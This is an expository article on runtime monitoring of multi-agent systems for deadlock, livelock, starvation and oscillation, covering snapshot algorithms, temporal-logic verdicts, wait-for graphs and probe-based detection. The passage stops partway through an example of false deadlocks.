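# Runtime monitoring of multi-agent systems for deadlock, livelock and oscillation

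## Deadlock, livelock and oscillation, and what a monitor does about them

Suppose two delivery robots, both working correctly, meet in a hospital corridor with just enough room for one to pass the other. If both follow the rule "stop until the way is clear", they stay stopped because each is blocking the other. If the rule is "step aside", both may move to the same side, then both to the other side, and repeat this until a battery runs out. A rule that the robot with the less urgent load gives way keeps the traffic flowing, but a robot carrying linen may then have to back out of corridors all morning.

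An agent is any program, robot or other controller that observes, decides and acts on its own. In a deadlock, agents stand still because each is waiting for another. In a livelock, they keep reacting to one another but make no progress. In starvation, one agent keeps waiting while others proceed. Oscillation occurs when several agents correct the same error at once and repeatedly push the system past its target, first one way and then the other. A monitor is a component that observes the running system, judges whether a failure is present, and may intervene. Monitoring is difficult in large part because a failed group can look like a slow one for quite a while.

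### The four failures and their healthy look-alikes

A deadlock is a state in which every member of a group of agents waits for another member, so none can proceed. Agents in an ordinary queue also wait, but a monitor can tell the two apart by tracing the chain from a waiting agent to the one it waits for, and so on. In a healthy queue the chain ends at an agent that is working, however slowly, whereas in a deadlock it never leaves the group, and waiting longer does not help.

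In a livelock, the agents keep acting but the joint task makes no progress. Oracle's Java tutorial also uses the corridor scene, with two people named Alphonse and Gaston, to illustrate program threads that are "too busy responding to each other to resume work". An exact definition needs a progress measure p(t), a number that rises only when the joint task comes closer to completion, such as parcels delivered rather than metres driven. The system is in livelock from time t₀ if the agents go on acting and p(t) = p(t₀) at every later time t. In a slow system, p also stays flat for long stretches but eventually rises.

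Starvation means that one agent is passed over indefinitely while others proceed. The group's total progress keeps rising, so the monitor has to track each agent's progress separately to detect the failure. In a slow but fair system, by contrast, an agent may wait a long time but eventually gets its turn.

Oscillation is the repeated swinging of a system quantity or a joint decision between values. It may die out, persist or grow. A small calculation shows how harmless agents can produce it. Let N cooling units all read the same error e, the number of degrees by which a hall is too warm, and let each unit remove a share g of that error before the next reading. Engineers call g the gain. The error after one round is

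e(k+1) = (1 − N·g) · e(k).

One unit with g = 0.3 leaves 70% of the error each round and settles smoothly. The gains of identical units add up, so five of them multiply the error by −0.5 each round. They overshoot, but the swings halve each time and soon die out. Eight units multiply the error by −1.4, so each swing is 40% larger than the last.

The categories overlap somewhat. The sidestepping robots also oscillate, since their positions swing from wall to wall, but the episode is a livelock because neither gets through. A thermostat may let the temperature swing by half a degree for years and still do its job. A monitor that detects a swing therefore still has to determine whether the swing matters.

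### Four conditions and five philosophers

Deadlock has the oldest and tidiest theory of the four. In *System Deadlocks*, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) gave the conditions that must all hold for one to occur:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource. Two robots cannot stand on the same patch of floor.
- Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more. Each robot stays on its own patch while it waits for the next.
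- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it. Nobody lifts a robot out of the corridor.
- Circular wait: the chain of waiting agents closes on itself, so that each agent is indirectly waiting for itself.

A deadlock cannot form if any one of these conditions is missing. UC Davis' *Four Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Deadlock*, a teaching handout, gives the argument for hold and wait that a process that had to release its resources whenever it requested new ones would no longer keep others from using them. In the corridor, an agent would release its space by reversing. When a resource comes in several interchangeable copies, such as a bank of chargers, a circle of waiting agents shows only that a deadlock is possible, because an agent outside the circle may still release a copy and let a waiting agent proceed.

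The standard exercise is the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher thinks, gets hungry, and needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. Suppose each philosopher picks up the right chopstick, waits for the left one, eats, and then puts both down. If all five pick up their right chopsticks at the same moment, each waits for a left chopstick that a neighbour is holding. All four conditions are then met, and nobody eats again.

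One repair is to have each philosopher put the first chopstick down after a minute without the second, and then try again. This ends the deadlock, but if all five keep the same time, it produces a livelock in which they pick up, wait, put down and pick up together. Pauses of random length would let them fall out of step. This is an example of symmetry breaking, which means making identical agents behave differently, by chance, rank or rule, so that they stop blocking each other. A rule that also works is to number the chopsticks from 1 to 5 and have everyone take the lower number first. The philosopher between chopsticks 5 and 1 then reaches first to the opposite side from the rest, which prevents a circle of philosophers each waiting for the next. Starvation is still possible, because if a philosopher's two neighbours eat in overlapping turns, the chopsticks on either side of that philosopher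 may never be free at the same time.

### Why testing the agents one by one misses the failure

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated something close to the corridor case on a grid. Two agents start in separate rooms joined by a single door, and each has a target in the other's room. An agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so an agent on its own does best by taking the shortest path. The experimenters prepared each agent without the other present. Both agents started at the same distance from the door, so they arrived together, and neither got through before the run ended at its 30-step limit. This happened both with agents that planned their routes and with agents that had learned them by trial and error. When the experimenters made one of the learning agents take a short detour before the door, the pair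 finished in 13 steps on average.

In their other task, collecting coins, one agent trailed behind its partner and reached every coin too late, which is starvation or near it. Both kinds of agent showed this kind of interference in 15 of 20 random coin layouts. These are toy worlds, and the experimenters chose the starting positions in the door task to bring about the clash, so the numbers carry no information about how often real robots jam. What the experiment does establish is a point of logic. Write F(π) for "the behaviour π meets the specification". Altmann and colleagues call a property emergent when

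F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

where ⊗ puts the agents together in one system and ∧ means "and". Every term on the right can be true while the left side is false. A tester who examines the agents singly only ever sees the right side.

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby doubts that better specifications could close the gap completely. He describes how a system can fail even after engineers have verified its components and its design. They may have overlooked a requirement, sometimes because it has no meaning at the level of the parts. "Collision", for example, applies to a whole car but not to its brakes, and a circle of waiting agents likewise exists only at the level of the system. Engineers may also have overlooked an interaction. For example, they may verify that A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run, C interferes with the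 interaction between A and B, and P fails even though A and B each still behave correctly. Rushby adds that this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

### Safety, liveness and the problem with "eventually"

Computer scientists divide the properties they want from a system into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something never happens, such as two robots colliding. A liveness property requires that "something useful eventually happens", as the course notes *liveliness and performance* put it, such as every parcel arriving. Dahlin (2011), in *Multi-object synchronization and Deadlock*, classifies deadlock under liveness. Two robots stuck nose to nose in a corridor don't collide, so they meet the safety requirement, but they violate liveness because their parcels never arrive.

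This distinction limits what a monitor can prove. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment, so a recording up to that moment proves it, but no finite recording can prove a breach of liveness, because the parcel might still arrive after the recording stops. Deadlock is an exception because the circle of waiting agents is a recognisable state. It is also a stable property, meaning that once true, it stays true unless something outside the system intervenes, so one accurate observation is enough to detect it.

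Livelock and starvation are harder to detect. The monitor has to replace "eventually" in the property it checks with a deadline, such as "within ten minutes". A deadline that is too short causes false alarms about systems that are merely slow, and one that is too long delays the detection of real failures. Choosing a good deadline requires some knowledge of how slow a healthy run can get, which nobody has yet for a new system.

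### Observing, judging and intervening

A monitor observes the system, judges whether it has failed, and may intervene. It collects data such as messages, positions, queue lengths and records of which agent holds which resource, then compares them with a definition of failure. To detect deadlock, it might draw a wait-for graph, which has an arrow from each waiting agent to each agent it waits for, and look for a cycle. Intervention covers every action that changes the running system, including issuing a warning, ordering one robot to reverse, and shutting the system down.

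The diagnosis and the remedy can fail independently. If a robot has left the corridor but its message reporting this has not yet arrived, the monitor detects a deadlock that no longer exists. Even when the diagnosis is right, the remedy may be poor. For example, if the monitor makes both robots back up and try again, they will meet again.

The alternative is to rule the failure out beforehand. Coffman and colleagues already discussed prevention and avoidance alongside detection and recovery. A proof of correctness covers every possible run, but only of a model of the system, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states. A monitor covers only a single run, but it observes the real system, including worn wheels and late messages. It also catches a failure only after it has begun, so a proof or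 a simple design rule is usually better where one is available.

Practice in operating systems seems to support this. The best-known avoidance method, the Banker's Algorithm, grants a request only if some order remains in which every thread could still obtain its declared maximum and finish. A University of Virginia course reading says its writer knows of no modern software that uses it. Rules built into the design are far more common. Where programmers cannot rely on those, they more often let the system detect the deadlock, kill a process and restart it than use the algorithm.

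Rushby likewise recommends monitors to catch what verification has missed. They should check each component's behaviour against the whole system's requirements and shut the component down if it violates them. They should also check the assumptions that components make about one another, and treat the source of a violation as failed. He adds "or self?" in brackets, which raises a fair doubt about which component has failed. In the corridor, neither robot was at fault because both followed their rules, but the monitor still has to move one of them.

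### Why the question has reached AI policy

AI developers now sell agents in which a language model chooses what to do next, and these agents increasingly interact with each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers still build and test them in isolation. Experiments with groups of language-model agents have begun to address this concern. One of the seven risk factors they list is "destabilising dynamics", which includes feedback loops, cycles and chaos.

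Their leading example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later research they cite, trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. They worry most about speed, because people cannot intervene when agents act much faster than humans do. They add that agents using similar strategies can all buy or sell at once in response to a common signal, and that a handful of AI models may soon make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, much like many cooling units relying on a single thermometer. They grant that cycles are not necessarily dangerous in themselves, although a cycle can spoil an auction whose rules work only if the bidding settles.

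Hammond and colleagues mostly propose research on monitoring and stabilising such dynamics. Early work suggests that learning agents can be designed so that some quantity stays constant while they adapt to each other, which makes their joint path more predictable. Nobody yet knows whether this scales to large systems. For safety-critical areas, they suggest that regulators could require mechanisms that monitor and stabilise the system, including enforced pauses or a return to earlier strategies when its behaviour crosses a threshold. Regulators might also stagger model updates, limit the size and frequency of learning updates, or cap the number of agents that interact. These suggestions are reasonable, but they don't specify how to build a monitor. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learners, and that they knew of no chaotic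 dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time.

Governments have since taken up the topic. In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, AI companies and state safety institutes. The meeting led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of the ten principles in its companion report on AI agents is multi-agent stability, which means resilience against failures that arise when agents interact and that safeguards on single agents cannot fully capture. Under this principle, developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and they trace how errors and feedback loops could spread, while deployers test the agents together even if each has passed its own evaluation. The contributors cite similar work elsewhere, including a research report by the Chinese standards committee TC260 that lists "conflict deadlock" and resource overload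 as threats to multi-agent systems.

They also count multi-agent stability among the most recently developed principles in the field, and the safeguards they cite reflect this. Several are fixed limits on how far damage can spread, how deep a chain of delegation may go, and how many agents may run at once. Such a limit can contain a livelock that nothing has detected, and the principle includes no method for detecting one. Under a separate principle on runtime assurance, the companion report does require monitoring to run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reporting. This is useful for deadlock even when agents are honest, because a robot in the corridor can report that it is waiting, but detecting the circular wait requires combining its report with the other robot's.

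## How a monitor sees the state of the whole system

A monitor combines reports that rarely describe the same moment. Each agent has access only to its own state, some messages are still in transit, and the monitor's requests take time to arrive.

### Logs and snapshots

A monitor can record the tool calls of language-model agents, as well as messages, positions and claims on resources. A tool call is a request to run a program, search a database or edit a file. The monitor logs each call's start time and result.

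An event log lists events in order. A snapshot records the global state at one moment, meaning the states of all agents and the messages in transit between them, but not the events that led to it. A monitor that knows the starting state and has a complete log can replay the log to work out the state at any point, but it cannot reconstruct the log from snapshots. If two snapshots an hour apart show a robot at the same charger, the robot may have stayed there or made ten deliveries in between. Replay becomes unreliable when the log is missing an entry. If the release of a charger goes unrecorded, every state computed afterwards shows the charger as taken.

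Agents' clocks also differ, so the order of events in their merged logs is partly a guess. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines verdicts that are the same for every ordering of independent events, so a monitor doesn't need to know, for example, which of two unrelated robots moved first.

### One token, counted as none or two

Suppose robots P and Q share the corridor using a token, a message that gives its holder the right to enter. They pass a single token back and forth. A monitor queries each robot to find out whether it has the token. If it queries P just after P has sent the token and Q just before the token arrives, both answer no, and the monitor counts no tokens. If it queries P while P still has the token and Q after the token has arrived there, both answer yes, and the monitor counts two. All four answers were correct when given, but the monitor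 has combined them into states that the system can never be in. A monitor acting on the count of zero might issue a replacement token, and then both robots could enter the corridor at once.

In 1985 Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, used a one-token system like this to work out what a correct reading requires. Including the messages in transit helps only if the readings match. Let n be the number of messages that P has sent to Q by the time P records its own state, and n′ the number that P has sent by the time somebody records the contents of the channel between them. A consistent reading requires

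n = n′.

If P records its state while it holds the token (n = 0) and the monitor reads the channel after P has sent it (n′ = 1), the token appears twice in the snapshot. If the monitor reads the channel before P sends the token (n′ = 0) and P records its state afterwards (n = 1), the snapshot omits the token. A consistent snapshot therefore requires n = n′, and a corresponding condition applies at Q's end of the channel. Together, these conditions imply that a snapshot must not show a message as received unless it also shows it as sent.

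### The snapshot algorithm, step by step

Stopping every robot for the reading would halt the work, and reading them all at the same instant would require a common clock. Chandy and Lamport found a way to do without either. Their algorithm uses a marker, a special message that separates what an agent sent before recording its state from what it sent afterwards. Any agent can start by recording its own state, and all agents then follow these rules:

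- After recording its state, an agent sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
- If a marker reaches an agent that has not yet recorded its state, the agent does so at once and records the channel that brought the marker as empty.
- If a marker reaches an agent that has already recorded its state, the agent records that channel as containing whatever arrived on it after the recording and before the marker.

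Let P start while it holds the token:

1. P records "token here", sends a marker to Q, and then passes on the token.
2. The marker reaches Q ahead of the token. Q records "no token", records the channel from P as empty, and sends a marker back.
3. The token reaches Q.
4. Q's marker reaches P. Nothing else has come from Q since P recorded its state, so P records the channel from Q as empty.

The pieces add up to exactly one token, at P.

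If Q starts the recording while the token is travelling towards it, Q records "no token" and sends a marker to P. When the token arrives, Q has not yet received a marker from P, so it records the token as a message in the channel from P. P receives Q's marker, records "no token", records the channel from Q as empty, and sends its own marker. Q stops recording the channel when that marker arrives. The total is again one token, this time in the channel. According to lecture slides from Princeton University (2019), a central server can gather the pieces after the recording ends.

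The algorithm assumes that channels deliver every message intact, in the order sent and after a finite delay. It also assumes that every agent records its state within finite time and that a path of channels leads from a starting agent to every other agent. Without ordered delivery, the token in the example could overtake the marker in step 2. Q would then also record "token here", and the snapshot would contain two tokens. If the network lost a marker, the recording would never finish.

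Robots can also affect each other without sending any message. Suppose P records its position and drives off, and Q sees the free spot and moves into it before P's marker arrives. When the marker arrives, Q records the same position, so the snapshot shows both robots in one place. Requiring Q to wait for a message from P before moving in would prevent this, because the message would arrive after the marker, and Q would already have recorded its old position.

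### What a single snapshot can settle

A correct snapshot may show a state that never occurred. In another of Chandy and Lamport's examples, two agents send each other a message, P first and then Q. P records its state before sending, but its marker travels slowly, so Q records its state only after sending its own message. The snapshot therefore shows Q's message on its way and P's not yet sent, as if Q had sent first. This does no harm, because neither message depended on the other and the agents could have sent them in that order. Chandy and Lamport swap such independent events one pair at a time to prove that, in general, the system could have reached the recorded state from its state at the start of the recording, and could have gone on from there to its actual state at the end.

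A consistent snapshot is enough to detect a stable property such as deadlock, which persists once it occurs. A deadlock in the recorded state therefore still exists when the recording ends. If the recorded state contains no deadlock, there was none when the recording began, but one may have formed since. The monitor has to keep taking snapshots, and the interval between them adds to the delay before it finds a deadlock. If agents can give up waiting on their own, deadlock is no longer stable, and a recorded deadlock may be gone by the time the recording ends. Stale reports can make a snapshot inconsistent and produce false deadlocks.

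A single snapshot is usually not enough to detect a livelock. A snapshot of the two sidestepping robots, both at the left wall, looks the same as one of two robots about to pass each other. Some livelocks are stable, such as the computations Chandy and Lamport mention that finish their useful work and then cycle "endlessly and uselessly". A monitor with a complete model of the agents could in principle work out from one state that they will never escape such a cycle. Few monitors have such a model, so most have to follow the progress measure over time. Detecting oscillation also requires a series of readings, because one reading that a hall is two degrees too warm doesn't show the direction or size of the swing.

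### True, false or undecided

No finite log can refute the claim that something will eventually happen, so *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives the monitor a third verdict, "inconclusive", beside true and false. LTL is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what always or eventually happens. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the log satisfies the property, false if every continuation violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) calls a log definitive when no extension could change the answer.

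For a system that runs indefinitely, this gives the following possibilities:

| Property | When it becomes true | When it becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel eventually arrives | On arrival | Never |
| The robots never collide | Never | At the first collision |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | Never | Never |
| The parcel arrives within T seconds | On arrival in time | When T seconds pass without it |
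| Every request gets an answer within T seconds | Never | At the first missed deadline |

A designer would like to guarantee that every request eventually gets an answer, but a monitor for this property would report "undecided" forever, because any open request may still be answered and a future request may go unanswered. If each answer has a deadline, the monitor can at least detect when a request misses it.

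The monitor can keep such a verdict up to date without rereading the whole log. *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the monitor carries forward an obligation, which is whatever the system still has to do for the property to hold. For a deadline, let E(T) mean "the parcel arrives within T steps". E(T) is true if the parcel is there now; otherwise, if T > 0, it becomes the obligation E(T − 1) at the next step. Starting from E(3), a missing parcel leaves E(2), then E(1), then E(0), and if it is still missing at that point, the verdict is false. The monitor only has to store the number of steps left.

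Herd and colleagues contrast this with an earlier debugging language that could only return true or false, and counted "not yet satisfied" as false. A parcel monitor built that way would raise an alarm about every parcel still in transit. Their own framework, designed for simulations, also checks properties of single agents, where starvation is visible, as well as properties of groups and the whole population.

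A deadline also requires the monitor to have its own timer, because deadlocked agents send nothing and a monitor that runs only when a message arrives would miss the failure. Some uncertainty does not go away with time. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds further verdicts for a monitor with an incomplete view, including one for a property that will remain undefined to the monitor whatever happens next. In that case, a better sensor would help.

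### How often to look

A monitor that reads positions at intervals, instead of logging every change, can miss what happens in between. Suppose two agents swap places at every step. A monitor that reads their positions every second step finds each agent in the same place every time and wrongly reports that neither is moving. Treating this as a standstill could lead to an attempt to get the agents moving, when they already move too much.

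The pattern repeats every two steps, so this monitor takes one sample per period. To capture a swing, it needs more than two samples per period. If P is the period, the interval Δ between samples must satisfy

Δ < P/2.

Exactly two samples per period would be enough for the swapping agents, but can miss a smooth swing. If a hall's temperature swings evenly around its target, it crosses the target twice per period, and a monitor that samples only at those moments reads the target temperature every time. Sampling too slowly can also make a swing look slower than it is. If the temperature has a period of 10 minutes and the monitor reads it every 9, the readings show a period of 90 minutes, and an engineer will look for a cause on the wrong timescale.

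The limit applies to the fastest oscillation in the system, which nobody knows in advance for a new system. Sampling at irregular intervals helps somewhat, because a regular oscillation cannot stay in step with it. It is often better to have each agent count its own moves, since a monitor that samples every second step still finds that the count has risen by two each time. A rising move count with a flat progress measure is evidence of a livelock and rules out a standstill.

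### One monitor or several

The simplest design is a central monitor that receives every event, but it becomes a bottleneck as the system grows. Giving each agent its own monitor spreads the load, but each monitor may detect no fault in its own part even though the system as a whole has gone wrong. In *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* ("MAS" stands for multi-agent system), Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017) worked out when this happens. They start from a protocol, a formal description of which messages the agents may exchange and in what order.

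In one example, colleagues are writing a paper. If the experiments go well, Alice asks Dave for a meeting; otherwise Carol asks Bob. The protocol allows only one of these requests. If Alice and Carol both send theirs, neither of their monitors reports an error, because each request is allowed on its own. In another example, Alice submits the paper once or twice, and Carol then tells Dave that the submission is complete. If Carol writes too early, no local monitor can detect the error, because none observes both Alice's submission and Carol's message.

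Splitting the monitors completely is safe if the protocol meets two conditions. Under "unique point of choice", alternative events must have an agent in common, whose monitor can then check that only one of them happens. "Connectedness for sequence" requires the same of consecutive events, so that some monitor can check their order. Two such events form a critical point if

involved(e₁) ∩ involved(e₂) = ∅,

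that is, if no agent takes part in both. DecAMon, their algorithm, searches the protocol for critical points and, for each one, places an agent from e₁ and an agent from e₂ under the same monitor. In the meeting example it is enough for Alice and Carol to share a monitor, while Bob and Dave can each have their own. Ferrando and colleagues prove that the resulting monitors detect a violation at a critical point exactly when a central monitor would.

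The computation usually took a few milliseconds on a laptop for small protocols. For a protocol with 15 agents and many critical points, listing all 5,632 safe groupings took about two minutes, but the first one was ready after 9 milliseconds.

How much a designer gains depends on what counts as an event. The examples above treat a message as a single event that involves both sender and receiver. On a slow network, sending and receiving are separate events, so even one message forms a critical point, because the receiver's monitor cannot verify that the sender sent it. If Alice writes to Bob and then to Carol in this case, DecAMon puts all three under one monitor, so monitoring is centralized again. A designer who trusts the network to deliver only genuine messages can relax this requirement. DecAMon's guarantee also covers only breaches of the protocol, so it may not cover agents that wait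 for each other forever without having sent a forbidden message.

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) presents a working central monitor for JaCaMo, a framework for programming multi-agent systems. A component called a sniffer copies every message between the agents. A second component turns each message into a record with fields such as sender, receiver and content, and sends it to a formal monitor, which checks it against the protocol. If the message breaks a rule, an optional monitor agent inside the system is notified and can warn the agents concerned. The agents need code to respond to the warning, but not to check the protocol.

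RV4JaCa was demonstrated on a chatbot that helps hospital staff allocate beds. One rule forbids the user to change the subject before the current exchange is finished. The journal version of *RV4JaCa* prints a log from January 2023 in which the chatbot suggests a bed for one patient and asks for confirmation, but the user asks about another patient and another bed. The monitor flags the message, and the chatbot apologises and says that it first needs an answer to its question. This is a proof of concept, and its use for detecting deadlock, livelock and oscillation is limited. RV4JaCa observes only messages, so it would miss a robot blocking a doorway. It also checks each message as it arrives, so it has nothing to check when an agent never replies.

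### Inferring failure from what teammates do

Sometimes the monitor cannot read the agents' messages, or the radio itself has failed. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, encountered this problem with helicopter pilot agents in a battlefield simulator. Three helicopters were to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. In one run, an attacker's sensor missed the waypoint, and it flew on with the scout. In another, an attacker never received the scout's call to join the attack and stayed behind indefinitely. None of the agents noticed these failures, because each took silence to mean that all was well. Human observers noticed quickly, because one helicopter was plainly behaving differently from the others.

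Kaminka and Tambe automated what those observers did. Their monitoring agent compares each teammate's behaviour with a library of plans and lists every plan that would explain it. If the teammates appear to be following different team plans, something has gone wrong. But behaviour can be ambiguous. A scout that flies ahead may have seen the waypoint and gone scouting, or may have missed it and still be on the original route.

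Kaminka and Tambe tested two ways of resolving the ambiguity on all eight combinations of who sees the waypoint and who misses it, with one attacker as the observer. The team disagreed about its plan in six of these. When the attacker chose the explanation with the most agreement, it raised no false alarms but missed two of the six disagreements. When it chose the explanation with the least agreement, it caught all six but raised false alarms in the other two cases. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on the degree of agreement can avoid both kinds of error. An observer can instead keep both explanations and ask its teammates only when the explanations conflict. It would have had to ask in four of the eight cases.

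Monitoring worked better when the whole team observed. The scout caught both failures that the attacker had missed, because it knew its own plan for certain and could see whether the attackers had landed. More generally, at least one member notices each disagreement, and nobody raises a false alarm, if any two team plans have a key agent whose visible behaviour differs between them, and all members watch the key agents and assume agreement wherever the behaviour allows it. The proof also requires that an agent's true plan is always among the explanations its observers consider, which is a strong demand on the plan library. Still, the result is a useful contrast to DecAMon, because splitting up a central monitor that already has every message can only lose information, whereas teammates who observe each other add information by knowing their own plans.

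The method detects only disagreement, so it misses cases where a team agrees on a plan but makes no progress. In one of the helicopter cases, the scout keeps searching for an enemy it never finds, perhaps because there is none, while the two attackers wait for its signal. The monitor raises no alarm because all three are following the same plan. To detect this, it would need a deadline for the search or a measure of progress towards the goal.

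## Detecting deadlock from who is waiting for whom

The helicopter pilots had to infer what had gone wrong from each other's behaviour. Detection is easier when a system records which agent holds each resource and which agents are waiting for it. The monitor can then build a wait-for graph and look for a deadlock in the pattern of its arrows, without knowing anything about the agents' plans.

### Four robots and two trolleys

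Suppose four hospital robots share a lift, a loading bay and two trolleys, and each keeps what it has until its current job is done:

- Ada has one trolley and is waiting for the lift.
- Ben has the lift and is waiting for the loading bay.
- Cleo is in the loading bay with a large load and needs both trolleys.
- Dan has the other trolley and is busy making a delivery.

This gives four arrows: Ada → Ben, Ben → Cleo, Cleo → Ada and Cleo → Dan. Starting from Ada, the monitor follows the arrows to Ben, to Cleo and back to Ada, which is a cycle. Dan will eventually return its trolley, but Cleo also needs Ada's, and Ada cannot move until Ben does. Ada, Ben and Cleo are therefore deadlocked, but Dan is not.

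Now suppose Cleo has a small load and either trolley will do. The arrows are the same, but there is no deadlock. Dan returns its trolley, Cleo loads it and leaves the bay, Ben moves in, and Ada gets the lift. So a cycle proves a deadlock only if each agent in it needs everything it is waiting for.

When an agent needs only one of the things it is waiting for, a deadlock requires a knot, which is a set of waiting agents that can all reach one another along the arrows and from which no path leads out. The small-load case has no knot, because the arrow from Cleo leads to Dan, which is still working. If Dan then needs the lift to finish its delivery, this adds the arrow Dan → Ben, and every path stays among the four waiting robots. All four are then deadlocked, even though Cleo still needs only one trolley.

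An extra arrow can also remove a deadlock. If Cleo can use any trolley and a fifth robot, Eve, is working with a third one, the arrow Cleo → Eve leads out of the knot and the deadlock disappears. A monitor with no record of Eve's trolley then reports a deadlock that isn't there. If Cleo needs all the trolleys, a missing arrow can instead hide a deadlock.

An agent can also be stuck without being part of the cycle or knot. A robot waiting only for Ada cannot proceed either. Knapp's 1987 survey, *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases*, gives the full rule for agents that need only one of the things they are waiting for. Such an agent is deadlocked if it belongs to a knot or can reach only deadlocked agents.

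Many real requests combine "and" with "or", such as "the lift and either trolley". Knapp knew of no familiar graph structure that identified a deadlock among such requests. Barbosa and Benevides later described a structure, the b-knot, and showed that a deadlock exists exactly when the graph contains one. A request for any k of n items can also be written with "and" and "or", but this takes k terms for each way of choosing k items from n. A request for any 5 of 10 chargers would take 5 × 252 = 1,260 terms, so it is better to store the number 5.

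The arrows may be uncertain. A database has a table of locks, but cars at a junction do not register what they are waiting for. *STCLocker* (2025), a method for testing self-driving vehicles, estimates the arrows from outside. It draws an arrow from vehicle A to vehicle B if A has stopped and a second test indicates that A intends to wait for B. It then searches the graph for cycles. Deadlock among language-model agents can be even harder to detect this way, because in the *DPBench* (2026) experiments the agents often waited by default and not in a true cycle.

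### Sending probes along the arrows

In a large system, there may be no single computer that has all the arrows. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) gives an algorithm, usually called Chandy–Misra–Haas, that finds a cycle without assembling the whole graph on any one computer. In the paper, a controller on each computer manages the local resources and agents. Here, for simplicity, each robot has its own controller.

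The controllers exchange short messages called probes. A probe (i, j, k) names the agent i for which the search began, the agent j whose controller is sending the probe, and the agent k that j is waiting for. The controller of k accepts the probe only if

- k is itself waiting,
- k has not yet granted everything that j requested from it, and
- the controller did not already know that i depends on k.

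The controller for k then records that i depends on k. If k and i are the same agent, it reports a deadlock. Otherwise, it sends a new probe to every agent that k is waiting for. When k resumes work, the controller erases these records.

In the version where Cleo needs both trolleys, a search for Ada goes as follows:

1. Ada's controller sends (Ada, Ada, Ben).
2. Ben is waiting, so its controller sends (Ada, Ben, Cleo).
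3. Cleo is waiting too, so its controller sends (Ada, Cleo, Ada) and (Ada, Cleo, Dan).
4. Dan is working, so its controller discards the probe. Ada's controller accepts the other one and reports a deadlock.

The probe's return proves that the whole cycle exists at that moment, although the controllers checked its arrows at different times. When Ada's controller accepts the last probe, Ada has not given Cleo the trolley. Cleo needs both trolleys, so it cannot have resumed since it forwarded the probe and cannot have left the bay for Ben. Ben, in turn, cannot have given Ada the lift, so all three have been waiting the whole time. The argument relies on messages between any two agents arriving in the order sent, so that a probe cannot overtake the request it concerns.

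Conversely, if Ada is already in a cycle when its search begins, the probe will return. A robot stuck behind the cycle but not in it never gets its own probe back, because the probe stays in the cycle once it gets there. Chandy and colleagues suggest that a controller that detects a deadlock could tell everyone waiting for the agents in it.

The proof fails if Cleo needs only one trolley, because Dan could have supplied it after Cleo forwarded the probe. For this case, Chandy and colleagues use queries and replies. A waiting agent sends a query to everyone it is waiting for. Each recipient that is also waiting forwards the first query it gets to everyone it is waiting for, and replies only after they have all replied. It replies to repeats of the same query at once if it has been waiting since the first. Working agents don't reply. If the agent that started the search receives replies to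 all its queries, it is deadlocked.

While Dan is delivering, it does not reply to Cleo, so Cleo cannot reply to Ben, Ben cannot reply to Ada, and nobody reports a deadlock. Once Dan starts waiting for the lift, it begins its own search. Its query reaches Ben, then Cleo, then both Ada and Dan, and Ada passes it on to Ben. Everyone is waiting, so all five queries get replies and Dan reports a deadlock. No robot can be the first to resume after replying, because one of the robots it waits for would have to resume before it. Chandy and colleagues prove that if every agent starts a new search whenever it begins to wait, the last agent to join a deadlock will detect it.

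A single search takes at most one probe for each ordered pair of communicating agents. If all N agents communicate with one another, the limit is

N · (N − 1),

or 9,900 probes for 100 agents. If each agent waits for at most two others, it falls to 200. The version with replies can take twice as many messages. These are costs per search, and every waiting agent may start one, but the traffic occurs mainly when agents have nothing else to do.

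Most cycles seem to be short. Knapp cites theoretical and empirical work on databases in which over 90% of cycles involved only two agents. Short cycles favour letting the computers involved communicate directly, since a central monitor would first have to collect every agent's arrows. The database results are only weak evidence about cycle lengths among robots in a crowded corridor.

With the probe method, all three robots may start searches and report the same deadlock. Knapp describes an algorithm by Mitchell and Merritt that avoids this when each agent waits for only one other. When an agent begins to wait, it takes a new number larger than both its own and that of the agent it is waiting for. Larger numbers then pass backwards along the arrows, from each agent to those waiting for it. In a cycle, exactly one agent eventually finds its own number on the agent it is waiting for and reports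 the deadlock.

Developers can add probes to existing software without rewriting it. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (2025) presents DDMon, a prototype for servers written in Erlang and Elixir. In Elixir, the programmer adds one line that replaces the standard server component with a monitored one. The monitors exchange probes, and a deadlock report lists the servers involved.

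### Deadlocks that never existed

A monitor that collects arrows at different times can find a cycle that was never there. Suppose that, on another morning, the robots' reports reach a central monitor as follows:

| Time | What happens | What the monitor records |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Ada, with a trolley, waits for the lift that Ben has | Ada → Ben |
| 9:00:05 | Ben leaves the lift and Ada takes it | Nothing yet, because the message is late |
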